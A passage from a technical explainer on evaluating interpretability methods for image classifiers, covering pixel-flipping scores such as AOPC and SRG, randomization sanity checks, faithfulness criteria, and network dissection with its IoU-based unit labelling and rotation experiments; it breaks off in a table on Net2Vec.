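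Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like heatmaps give their lowest scores to large blocks of plain colour, and painting over those blocks removes little that the network needs. The second is that gradient × input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so these pixels are removed first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output on those could hardly rise. Both methods beat random order on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, though they did worse than random over all images.

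"Least relevant" is therefore ambiguous for heatmaps with negative scores. It can mean the pixels that count most strongly against the class, as it did here, or the pixels closest to zero, which Bach and colleagues flipped in their images of digits.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether individual images agreed about which heatmap method was best. They borrowed a statistic from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same candidates alike. Here each image plays the part of an examiner and the heatmap methods are the candidates. Krippendorff's α measures the agreement:

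α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. After 100 pixels, the results were:

| Order and replacement | α with the edge detector | α without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
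| Most relevant first, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Least relevant first, random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and even the highest value here falls well short.

These numbers are easier to interpret with only two heatmap methods. If one method wins on a share p of a large set of images, α is about (2p − 1)². An α of 0.48 corresponds to winning on 85% of the images, and an α of 0.13 to winning on 68%. If the better method wins on only 55%, α is 0.01. Over 10,000 images, a 55% share is far too large to be due to chance, so the average could reliably rank the two methods even though the winner on the next image would be almost a coin toss.

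The average AOPC can help someone choose a default method, but it is weak evidence about which of two heatmaps to trust for a particular photograph. Tomsett and colleagues point out that earlier work, including the 2015 comparison, reported only averages, not the spread between images.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the score is faulty, because even a perfect test would rank two methods inconsistently from image to image if their heatmaps were equally good. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the network, the heatmap methods and the score. They present their study of one network as an illustration of what can go wrong.

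Another of their results points to a problem with the score. For each heatmap method, they calculated the correlation across images between the AOPCs from the two orders. It was positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, so a SHAP heatmap that looked good by one test tended to look bad by the other. We would expect this if some images are more fragile, so that the output drops whichever pixels are changed first. AOPC for a single image would then partly measure the image's fragility. Subtracting the AOPC for a random order on the same image would remove some of this effect.

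### Forty ways to remove a region

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) varied the test much more widely. It ranked six heatmap methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 schemes, which combined five replacements, four numbers of segments per image (from 25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. The replacements were the average colour, content from another training image, a colour drawn from the same image, simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels, and content generated by a diffusion model.

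The 40 schemes produced 17 different rankings with the most relevant segments first and 23 with the least relevant first. These counts make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because two nearly tied methods that swap places create a new ranking. But the first place changed too, as their comparison of three well-known methods shows:

| Replacement | Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
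| Another training image | Most relevant first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Sensitivity |
| Another training image | Least relevant first | LRP | Sensitivity | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant first | LRP | Sensitivity | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Sensitivity |

Integrated Gradients ranges in rank from first to last, while LRP beats sensitivity in all four cases. That part of the 2015 result holds in these tests, which use newer networks and different replacements.

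To find out which schemes are trustworthy, Blücher and colleagues replaced segments in random order and tracked the output for the original class. They averaged the output over the curve from the intact image to one with every segment replaced, and called the result the R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope) score. A high score means that the network still recognizes the photograph when much of it has been replaced. The score involves no heatmap and is the same random baseline that region flipping already uses.

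R-OMS depended most on the choice of replacement, then on the number of segments, and then on the network. Diffusion gave the highest scores. Content from other training images gave low scores, apparently because the network received conflicting pieces of two photographs. One of the two ResNet-50s kept making confident predictions even when average-coloured patches covered much of the image. It had been trained on heavily altered photographs, and Blücher and colleagues think it had learned to ignore plain patches.

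R-OMS has a weakness as a measure of reliability, since a "replacement" that left the photograph untouched would score highest. A diffusion model that redraws a dog's missing eye may score well partly because it restores the evidence. However, Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion gave a vision transformer nearly the same R-OMS as deleting its tokens, which adds nothing to the image. The two methods also produced similar activity inside the network.

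Sorting the schemes by R-OMS revealed a pattern in the rankings. When the test started with the most relevant segments, the rankings from schemes with high R-OMS all agreed. When it started with the least relevant segments, the rankings agreed most at medium R-OMS, though less completely than in the first version. At low R-OMS, random order scored better than established heatmap methods in both versions of the test.

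Rankings can change partly because tests differ in how far they allow a heatmap to beat random removal. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.2 under random removal. Removing the most relevant segments first can't push the average below 0, so a heatmap can beat random removal by at most 0.2. Removing the least relevant segments first could keep the average as high as 1, a gain of up to 0.8. If the average under random removal is 0.8, these limits are reversed.

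Blücher and colleagues therefore added the two gains together:

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

- M is the average output when the most relevant segments go first.
- L is the average output when the least relevant go first.
- R is the average output under random removal, which is R-OMS.

R cancels, so the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area between the two curves. A random heatmap scores zero on average. Across the 40 schemes, SRG gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across schemes was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate gains.

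SRG may also reduce the distortion from artificial edges. Removing a heatmap's top regions creates fewer edges when those regions are clustered, which keeps the output higher. A higher output lowers the heatmap's score when the top regions are removed first and raises it when they are removed last, so the two effects should partly cancel, though Blücher and colleagues didn't test this.

### Is a consistent ranking a correct one?

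Tomsett and colleagues note that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be valid. In their own experiment, for example, removing the least relevant pixels first gave the same ranking with both replacements, but that ranking placed an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, at or near the top. Someone choosing a test only for its consistency would have preferred this one to the test that ranked the edge detector low.

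SRG is harder to dismiss because its results also matched those from removing the most relevant segments first and filling them in with a reliable replacement. But both tests are versions of region flipping, so they could share the same faults.

When the two orders rank the heatmaps differently, the result can also depend on how the two gains are weighted. In the boat example, summing the scores over the steps puts the hull-first heatmap ahead by 0.3 in one order and the sail-first heatmap ahead by 0.2 in the other. SRG adds the gains with equal weight, so it ranks the hull-first heatmap higher. If the second order counted twice, the sail-first heatmap would win by 0.4 to 0.3. Equal weights are a reasonable convention, but they aren't derived from any property of the network.

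Even a consistent ranking may not hold for another network. Gradient × input, which ranked first in one of Tomsett and colleagues' tests, scored only 0.05 in Blücher and colleagues' final SRG comparison on ResNet-50, barely above random. LRP scored 0.35 and sensitivity 0.25. Ignoring the signs of the gradient × input values raised the method's score to 0.19.

### When two tests contradict each other

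A quite different kind of test would be a better check on region flipping. One candidate is Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, which leaves the image unchanged and replaces the network's weights with random ones from the top layer down.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that region replacement and the randomization test rank heatmap methods differently. They used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than those three methods because their heatmaps changed too little.

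Region flipping may give high scores to heatmaps that ignore the upper layers of the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that such heatmaps can't explain a decision, because the last layer determines the predicted class. They found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had made guided backpropagation look even less sensitive to randomization of the early layers than it is. But in their own experiments, its heatmaps stayed the same when they randomized the last layer.

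Sixt and colleagues also explain how LRP can lose information about the class being explained. In a version that passes back only positive contributions, each layer distributes relevance in non-negative proportions that are fixed for a given image. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that lower layer. All the relevance starts on the first neuron when explaining class A, and on the second when explaining class B.

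| Layers passed | Explanation of A | Explanation of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

Each layer mixes the relevance further, and after three layers the two explanations are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of non-negative steps generally behave this way. On VGG-16, this version of LRP gave practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. In their experiments, the version that Samek and colleagues used in 2015 had the same problem, but LRP's basic rule did not.

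Region flipping would rarely expose this fault, because most ImageNet photographs show one main kind of object and the usual test tracks only the predicted class. A heatmap that marks the object's outlines and textures can do well on this test without distinguishing evidence for "cat" from evidence for "dog", since flipping those regions lowers the network's scores for both. A better test would use a photograph of a cat beside a dog, flip the regions ranked highest for "cat", and check whether the "cat" score falls more than the "dog" score.

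Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to introduce LRP, argue that the randomization test is a poor way to rank heatmaps, partly because it favours noisy ones. A method does better on the test when its heatmaps before and after randomization are less similar, and two heatmaps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as possible. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based heatmaps may do well partly for this reason.

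They also argue that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so an accurate heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after the randomization. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals.

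Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues considered a neuron with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as strong as the other. By their formula, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Heatmaps would therefore keep highlighting the same places after randomization.

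Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute the importance of strong activations. They traced heatmaps back from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the weakest 10% that were above zero. In the higher layers of VGG-16, the two sets of heatmaps were nearly the same. They propose that guided backpropagation and LRP partly reconstruct the input image, keeping the parts that activate many neurons. In their account, the heatmaps survive randomization because this reconstruction also happens with random weights. The same heatmaps do well under region flipping because destroying parts that activate many neurons also disrupts the network's decision. They tested the explanation for randomization directly, but only argued for the link to region flipping.

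The criticisms of the randomization test are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check that a heatmap depends on the weights, and they concede that region flipping has its own problems with altered images. But their criticisms don't explain the nearly identical heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel, because that comparison involves neither random weights nor noise. A heatmap can therefore score high under region flipping without showing which class the important parts of the image support.

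### What does a "faithful" heatmap claim?

Researchers usually describe region flipping as a test of whether a heatmap is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the network behaves on a given image. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this definition is incomplete because it doesn't specify what a heatmap implies about the network, which altered inputs test that implication, or how to combine the results. In their terms, AOPC compares the original image with versions missing the top-ranked regions, checks for a drop in the output, and averages the drops.

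They illustrate the problem with a model that has four inputs and a score of 20 when all are present. Three explanations choose different pairs as the most important:

| Top two inputs | Score after removing them | Score when only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6 |

If the top inputs are meant to be the ones the score depends on, the best pair is inputs 3 and 4, because removing both lowers the score most. If they are meant to be enough by themselves, the best pair is inputs 2 and 3. Occlusion would pick inputs 1 and 2, because removing inputs 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, but that pair does worst by both standards. This happens even though adding an input never lowers the model's score.

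On this view, the two removal orders rank heatmaps differently because they test different claims, and the right order depends on how someone will use the heatmap. Removing the most relevant regions first suits an engineer who wants to know which part of a photograph to cover to stop a mistake, while removing the least relevant first suits someone who wants to crop the photograph without changing its label.

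This account fits the two orders better than it fits the choice between grey, noise and generated content. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement is part of the claim or only a means of testing it. If the question is what the network would do if a region were missing, the replacement is a means of testing. A ranking that changes with the replacement then shows that at least one replacement is also measuring something else.

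## How did network dissection match units to labelled concepts?

Occlusion and region flipping both start from an image and a network's output for it, so they don't show what a single unit responds to across thousands of images. To find that out, researchers usually looked at the images that activated the unit most strongly and named what they had in common, whereas network dissection uses a program to choose the name.

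### Sixty images and a common theme

The method automated a procedure from 2014, when Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to name the units of their scene and object networks. They used each unit's measured receptive field to isolate the region of an image to which the unit responded. A worker saw the 60 regions that had activated a unit most strongly and did three things:

1. Name the theme they had in common, in any words, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
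2. Mark the images that did not fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

Zhou and colleagues defined a unit's precision as the share of images that fitted the theme. In an example on lecture slides from Georgia Tech, the theme was "pool table" and the precision was 70%, so 18 of the 60 images did not fit. To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could submit their answers only after marking all three as not fitting the theme. The comparison of themes between layers included only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

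Workers could write anything, so their findings weren't limited to a fixed list of words, but this made precision hard to compare between units. A worker who writes "animal" will find fewer misfits than one who writes "dog" for the same 60 images. The six groups also left room for disagreement. On the slides, for example, "pool table" is an object but "dinner table" is a scene.

Workers also never saw the images to which a unit did not respond. Zhou and colleagues found six units that each responded to a particular type of lamp. The top images for such a unit may all show lamps, giving it a precision of 100%, even though it does not respond to most lamps. The work was also slow, because the five layers in the study have 1,376 units, and labelling them all meant judging 82,560 images per network.

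In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues translated the workers' themes for the last pooling layer by hand into the object categories of SUN, a database with 8,220 fully outlined photographs. They then measured how well each unit's active region overlapped with the outlines of the object the workers had named. Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with a program that tests every unit against every concept in a large collection and keeps the best match.

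### A dictionary made of outlines

The collection is called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". Bau and colleagues assembled its 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts from five existing datasets. Outlined objects come from ADE and Pascal-Context, parts such as legs from Pascal-Part, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD).

| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
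|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Computed from the pixels |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | DTD |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

The category counts add up to 1,376 concepts, not 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. A door, for example, can be an object in a room or part of a car. The program that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released assigns each label one primary category, the one where it has the most coverage.

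To combine the five collections, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms into single English words and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They also excluded 29 words as too general, such as "machine" for a car. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

The number of images per concept varies widely. On average, a colour appears in more than 1,500 times as many images as a scene does, and a concept needs only ten images to be included. For the rarest concepts, one or two unusual photographs could change the score considerably.

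People marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. So in a photograph of a bedroom, every pixel counts as "bedroom", including those of the lamp.

### From activation maps to a label

The program treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept, and grades the result. It works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record each unit's activation map.
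2. For each unit k, find the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, blending smoothly between neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation).
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These are the unit's active pixels.
5. Compare the active pixels with the labelled pixels of every concept c and compute the overlap.
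6. Keep the concept with the highest overlap, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04.
7. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

- M_k(x) is the set of pixels in image x where unit k is active.
- L_c(x) is the set of pixels in image x with the label c.
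- The vertical bars count the pixels in a set.
- Both sums run over images, so the program adds up all the pixels before it divides.

An IoU of 1 would mean that the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels. Unlike the workers' precision, IoU falls when a unit misses lamps as well as when it responds to other things, because both enlarge the union.

In AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, each activation map in the fifth convolutional layer has 13 by 13 values. Over all of Broden, this makes about 10.7 million values per unit, and the threshold leaves about 53,500 of them active. These could be scattered, averaging less than one per image, or fill a few hundred images completely. Setting the threshold separately for each unit makes units comparable even when one produces much larger values than another. It also means that practically every unit marks the same number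 of positions, whether or not those positions have anything in common. Even a meaningless unit will have a best match among the 1,197 concepts, so the method needs a minimum score.

Enlarging the maps limits how precise the match can be. Neighbouring values in AlexNet's fifth layer are 16 pixels apart in the original image, so the active regions are too smooth to follow the edge of a chair leg. The original program places each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer article on the method, that a unit may respond to something off-centre, which would shift its region by a few pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later version of the program, enlarges the maps with a faster method, which produces slightly different labels or scores.

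### Which images count?

The program scores each concept only on images that have at least one label from the same category, such as texture. Nobody labelled textures in the ADE photographs, so a striped curtain there has no "striped" label. If the program included those photographs when it scored "striped", it would count a unit's correct response to the curtain as a mistake.

This rule avoids false penalties, but it also makes some concepts easier to match. The texture labels cover at most about 6,600 images (47 textures with an average of 140 images each), roughly a tenth of Broden. A unit's activations in the other images don't affect its texture scores.

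Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, 1,000 of them in texture images. "Striped" images contain 3,000 pixels in total, and the unit is active on 600 of them. Its IoU for "striped" counts only pixels in texture images, so it is 600 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 600), or 0.18. If the other 4,000 active pixels also counted, the IoU would be 600 / (5,000 + 3,000 − 600), or 0.08. The texture score is 0.18 whether those 4,000 pixels show real stripes, faces or a mix of both. Object labels are tested on a much larger and more varied set of photographs.

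### One unit, pixel by pixel

Now suppose the images that count for "lamp" contain a million pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them (0.5%), lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are both active and part of a lamp. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels, so

IoU = 2,000 / 23,000 = 0.087

The unit passes the cut-off of 0.04. If "lamp" is also its best match, the program labels it a lamp detector.

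The score looks low partly because the threshold leaves the unit active on only 5,000 pixels. Even if all of them fell on lamps, its IoU would be 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25, and 0.087 is about a third of that maximum. Two-fifths of the unit's active pixels fall on lamps, and they cover a tenth of the lamp pixels.

How hard the cut-off is to meet depends on how much of the data set the concept covers. The next table again uses a million pixels, 5,000 of them active, and varies only the size of the concept. The "by chance" column shows the overlap expected if the active pixels were unrelated to the concept.

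| Pixels the concept covers | Overlap by chance | Overlap needed to pass | Share of active pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 231 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 962 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 4,039 | 81% |
| 150,000 | 750 | Cannot pass | |

For the smallest concept, a unit can pass even when 95% of its active pixels fall outside it. For a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels, four-fifths of the active pixels must fall on it. No unit can pass for a concept larger than 125,000 pixels, an eighth of the total, because even if all 5,000 active pixels fall on the concept, the ratio is below 0.04. This limit matters most for colours, because every image has colour labels and so every image counts, while each unit is active on only about 0.5% of the pixels. If a colour such as black covers more than an eighth of Broden, no unit can qualify as a detector of it, even one that responds only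 to black.

### Counting concepts instead of units

Several units in a layer often match the same concept, so Bau and colleagues summarized a layer by its number of unique detectors, which counts each concept once. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where they worked, published unit-by-unit listings. One of them, *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, describes AlexNet's fifth layer at one stage of training on scenes. Six of the 102 units match "grass", with IoU scores from 0.04 to 0.13, and together they add one to the count of 64. The best match in the layer is a "car" unit with an IoU of 0.19.

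MIT CSAIL's listing for an earlier stage of training, *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, includes ten "grass" units and at least nine "sky" units. Between the two stages, the number of concepts more than doubled but the number of matched units rose by only 16%, so counting units alone would have missed most of the change.

The number of distinct concepts depends on how labels are counted. "Skyscraper" contributes two of the 64 concepts because Broden lists it both as an object and as a scene. A sample plotting script in the released code does not follow the rule of one label per unit. It takes a unit's best label in each of the six categories, so a unit that passes the threshold for both "grass" and "green" adds to two categories. The script's totals are therefore not directly comparable with those from the listings.

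### Did people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the program's labels against human judgement on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 205 kinds of scene. The human labels came from the earlier research on naming units by hand. Zhou and colleagues explain in the 2017 article that three people independently described each unit after seeing its top image patches, and rated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one if all three differed. Other raters then decided whether that description was valid, and the unit counted as interpretable if they accepted it.

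The main comparison used only these interpretable units. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted. They also saw a label, which was a word or short phrase, and said whether it described most of the patches. Human and program labels appeared in random order, and raters did not know which was which.

| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
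|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages leave out every unit whose human label had failed the first vote. In the first layer, 37% is 21 of the 57 interpretable units, and those 21 make up 22% of all 96 units. In the fifth layer, 71% is 138 of 194, and those 138 make up 54% of all 256. Nobody tested the program's labels for the other 62 units in that layer, so the true share for the whole layer could be from 54% to 78%.

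Leaving those units out favours the human labels, because all of them had already passed one vote and the program's labels had not. Human labels for all 256 units would probably have scored below 91%. But it also removes the units that people found hardest to describe, and the program might have labelled those poorly too.

Bau and colleagues call the program's labels comparable to human descriptions at the highest layer. That seems generous, since raters rejected 29% of the program's labels there and only 9% of the human ones. The 2017 article's breakdown shows that the gap was widest for textures. Among the fifth layer's 23 texture units, raters accepted 39% of the program's labels and 96% of the human ones. For its 114 object units, the figures were 75% and 90%. The program did slightly better than humans on scenes, with 86% against 81%, but with only 21 scene units, the difference is a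 single unit.

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's vocabulary. Its colours and textures were enough to describe only a minority of the units that people could describe well.

Some disagreements are harder to settle. People described one unit in the fourth layer as "windows" where the program assigned "chequered", and another as "horizontal lines" where the program assigned "crosswalk". A wall of windows is also a chequered pattern, so the top images may fit both descriptions equally well. The "chequered" label may also result partly from the rule about which images count, because a unit's responses to ordinary photographs don't lower its score for a texture label.

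The check has two further limits. Raters judged the labels from each unit's top images, the same kind of evidence that workers had used in 2014. Their approval therefore shows that a person might have chosen the label after looking at those images, not that it fits the unit's behaviour across Broden. The check also appears to have included labels that scored below 0.04, since it covered 194 units in the fifth layer, whereas only 102 passed that cut-off in the listing for a network of the same design. If so, it tested the labels but did not show whether 0.04 was a sensible cut-off.

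### Where did the judgement go?

Network dissection uses a program to label units, so nobody has to look at 60 images and think of a theme, decide how broad it should be, or choose which images fit it. Two people who run the same program on the same network get the same labels. The process is also quick, taking about 40 minutes for one layer of AlexNet, according to the original program's instructions.

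People still made most of those decisions, but earlier and for all units at once. The annotators of the five collections decided where a lamp ends and the table begins. Bau and colleagues decided which words to merge and which to exclude, so a unit can match "leg" but not "left leg". In 2014, a worker could write down whatever the images suggested. Broden has no concept for the corners of rooms, so a unit that responds to them cannot get that label, as Zhou and colleagues note in the 2017 article. They also point out that a unit might respond only to the legs of wooden stools. Its overlap with "chair" would be low because it misses the rest of every chair, so the program might not count it as a detector of anything.

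The 0.5% activation threshold also affects which labels units receive. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4%. The program found fewer objects with stricter thresholds and matched more units to general concepts, such as colours and textures, with looser ones. This fits the way IoU is calculated, since a larger active region can overlap more fully with a concept that covers a large part of the data set. At loose thresholds, for example, "brown" was the best label for both a unit sensitive to paintings and one sensitive to horses. They preferred 0.5% because it brings out more specific concepts.

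The listing of 102 units gives scores rounded to two decimals, which is enough to work out how much the counts would change if the cut-off were slightly different from 0.04.

| Cut-off | Units that pass | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 118 | 70 |
| 0.040 | 102 | 64 |
| 0.045 | 90 | 57 |

With a cut-off of 0.035, the layer has detectors for lamps and for the sky. At 0.04 it has neither, and at 0.045 it also loses its only detectors for waterfalls and pool tables. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in all their networks but not how the networks ranked. The count is therefore more reliable for comparing two networks than for measuring how many concepts one of them has learned.

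## What did counting matched units show that looking had not?

Network dissection gives each unit a label, which makes sense only if single units are a natural way to divide up what a layer represents. If arbitrary mixtures of units matched concepts just as well, the labels would reveal little about how the network organizes its knowledge. In 2013, researchers who looked at pictures concluded that mixtures were just as good, but counting matched concepts in 2017 showed that mixtures were worse.

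### The same pictures from random mixtures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of naming a unit after the images that activate it most. If φ(x) is the list of values that a layer's units produce for image x, that habit means searching for the images with the largest

⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product simply reads off unit i. They replaced e_i with a list of random weights v, and searched for the images with the largest weighted sum of all the units.

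Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random mixtures of units, in a network trained on MNIST digits and in AlexNet. They used images that the networks had not seen in training. The top images for one MNIST unit and for one random mixture were nearly all 2s. In AlexNet, the top photographs for both units and random mixtures also seemed to have common themes. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was "no distinction" between single high-level units and random combinations, and that the meaning lay in the layer's activity as a whole.

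The evidence was a few rows of images, with no raters and no count of how often a theme appeared. Some themes were also rather flexible, such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Because there are only ten digits, a row of top images can easily share a stroke. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the images.

### Rotating a layer

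Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with network dissection. The 256 values that AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer produces at each position can serve as the coordinates of a point in 256-dimensional space. Rotating the axes of this space leaves the distances between points unchanged, but each rotated unit becomes a weighted sum of all the original ones.

In an example with two units, the first responds to lamps, the second responds to grass, and the rotation is 45 degrees.

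| Region | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated unit 1: (unit 1 + unit 2) / √2 | Rotated unit 2: (unit 2 − unit 1) / √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| Grass | 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The first rotated unit doesn't distinguish lamps from grass, and the second still detects grass, so the layer has lost its lamp detector. The layer still has all its information about lamps, though, because subtracting the second rotated value from the first and dividing by √2 recovers the original value of unit 1.

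For the real layer, Bau and colleagues filled a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers and adjusted its rows until they all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. This gives a rotation Q chosen uniformly from all possible rotations. The 256 squared weights in each row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. A lamp unit therefore contributes about a sixteenth of its value to each rotated unit, mixed with contributions from the 255 other units.

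If f(x) is the layer's original output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). A network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as the original, since Qᵀ undoes the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also checked in the 2017 article that a network can learn to use rotated values. They kept the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained its upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original values and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

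The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, a count of the different concepts matched by at least one unit. For a layer with 64 matched concepts, like the one in MIT CSAIL's listing, an 80% drop would leave about 13.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged, α = 1 is the full rotation, and values in between follow the shortest path between them. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full-rotation experiment ten times each on networks trained on Places365, a collection of images of 365 kinds of scene, and on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, and it dropped more on Places365, where the network had more detectors before rotation.

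### Why the pictures had looked equally good

If concepts appeared along most directions in the layer's space, a rotation would change which concepts the units matched but not how many. The large drop in that number is strong evidence against this. Lost information or accuracy can't explain the drop, since the rotation preserves both.

The pictures were misleading because they showed only each unit's strongest responses. Zhou and colleagues describe a rotated unit whose best match was "head". Its top image patches looked highly consistent, but its IoU, which measures overlap with the labelled pixels, was lower than that of the original head unit. Missing some heads and responding slightly less strongly to other things both lower a unit's IoU, but neither is visible in a handful of top patches.

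Szegedy and colleagues had drawn an analogy with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Rotating those vectors changes nothing that matters, so their individual entries probably have no meaning. Convolutional layers differ because rectification sets negative values to zero for each unit separately. Rectifying along other axes would give a different result, which may be why training favours the original ones. The rotation experiment didn't test this explanation.

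The 80% figure is the share of matches that fell below the 0.04 cut-off, not the amount of overlap the average unit lost, and many of the matches in MIT CSAIL's listing were close to the cut-off to begin with. The two studies may have examined different layers. Szegedy and colleagues discussed the last layer of features before classification, while Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer, which in AlexNet is followed by fully connected layers.

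### What a random mixture can't test

Beating random mixtures is a weak test of whether single units are the best detectors. Suppose the best lamp detector in a layer of 256 units is an equal mixture of four of them. Each of those four units is 60 degrees away from the mixture. After a random rotation, even the closest of the 256 rotated units would almost certainly be more than 70 degrees away, because two random directions in a space with 256 axes are usually almost at right angles. The original layer would therefore beat the rotated one even though none of its units was the best lamp detector.

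Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single units with mixtures chosen for the purpose. For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

- A_k(x) is the activation map of unit k, and T_k is the same threshold that network dissection uses.
- 1[…] is 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere.
- w_k is the learned weight of unit k.
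- σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and positions above ½ count as part of the concept.

Using a single unit amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. They learned the weights on one part of Broden and compared the mixture with the best single unit on another part. A second test asked only whether the concept was somewhere in the image, using each unit's average activation. Most of the experiments used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of concepts for which the mixture did at least as well as the single unit:

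| Convolutional layer | Outlining the concept | Recognizing that it is present |
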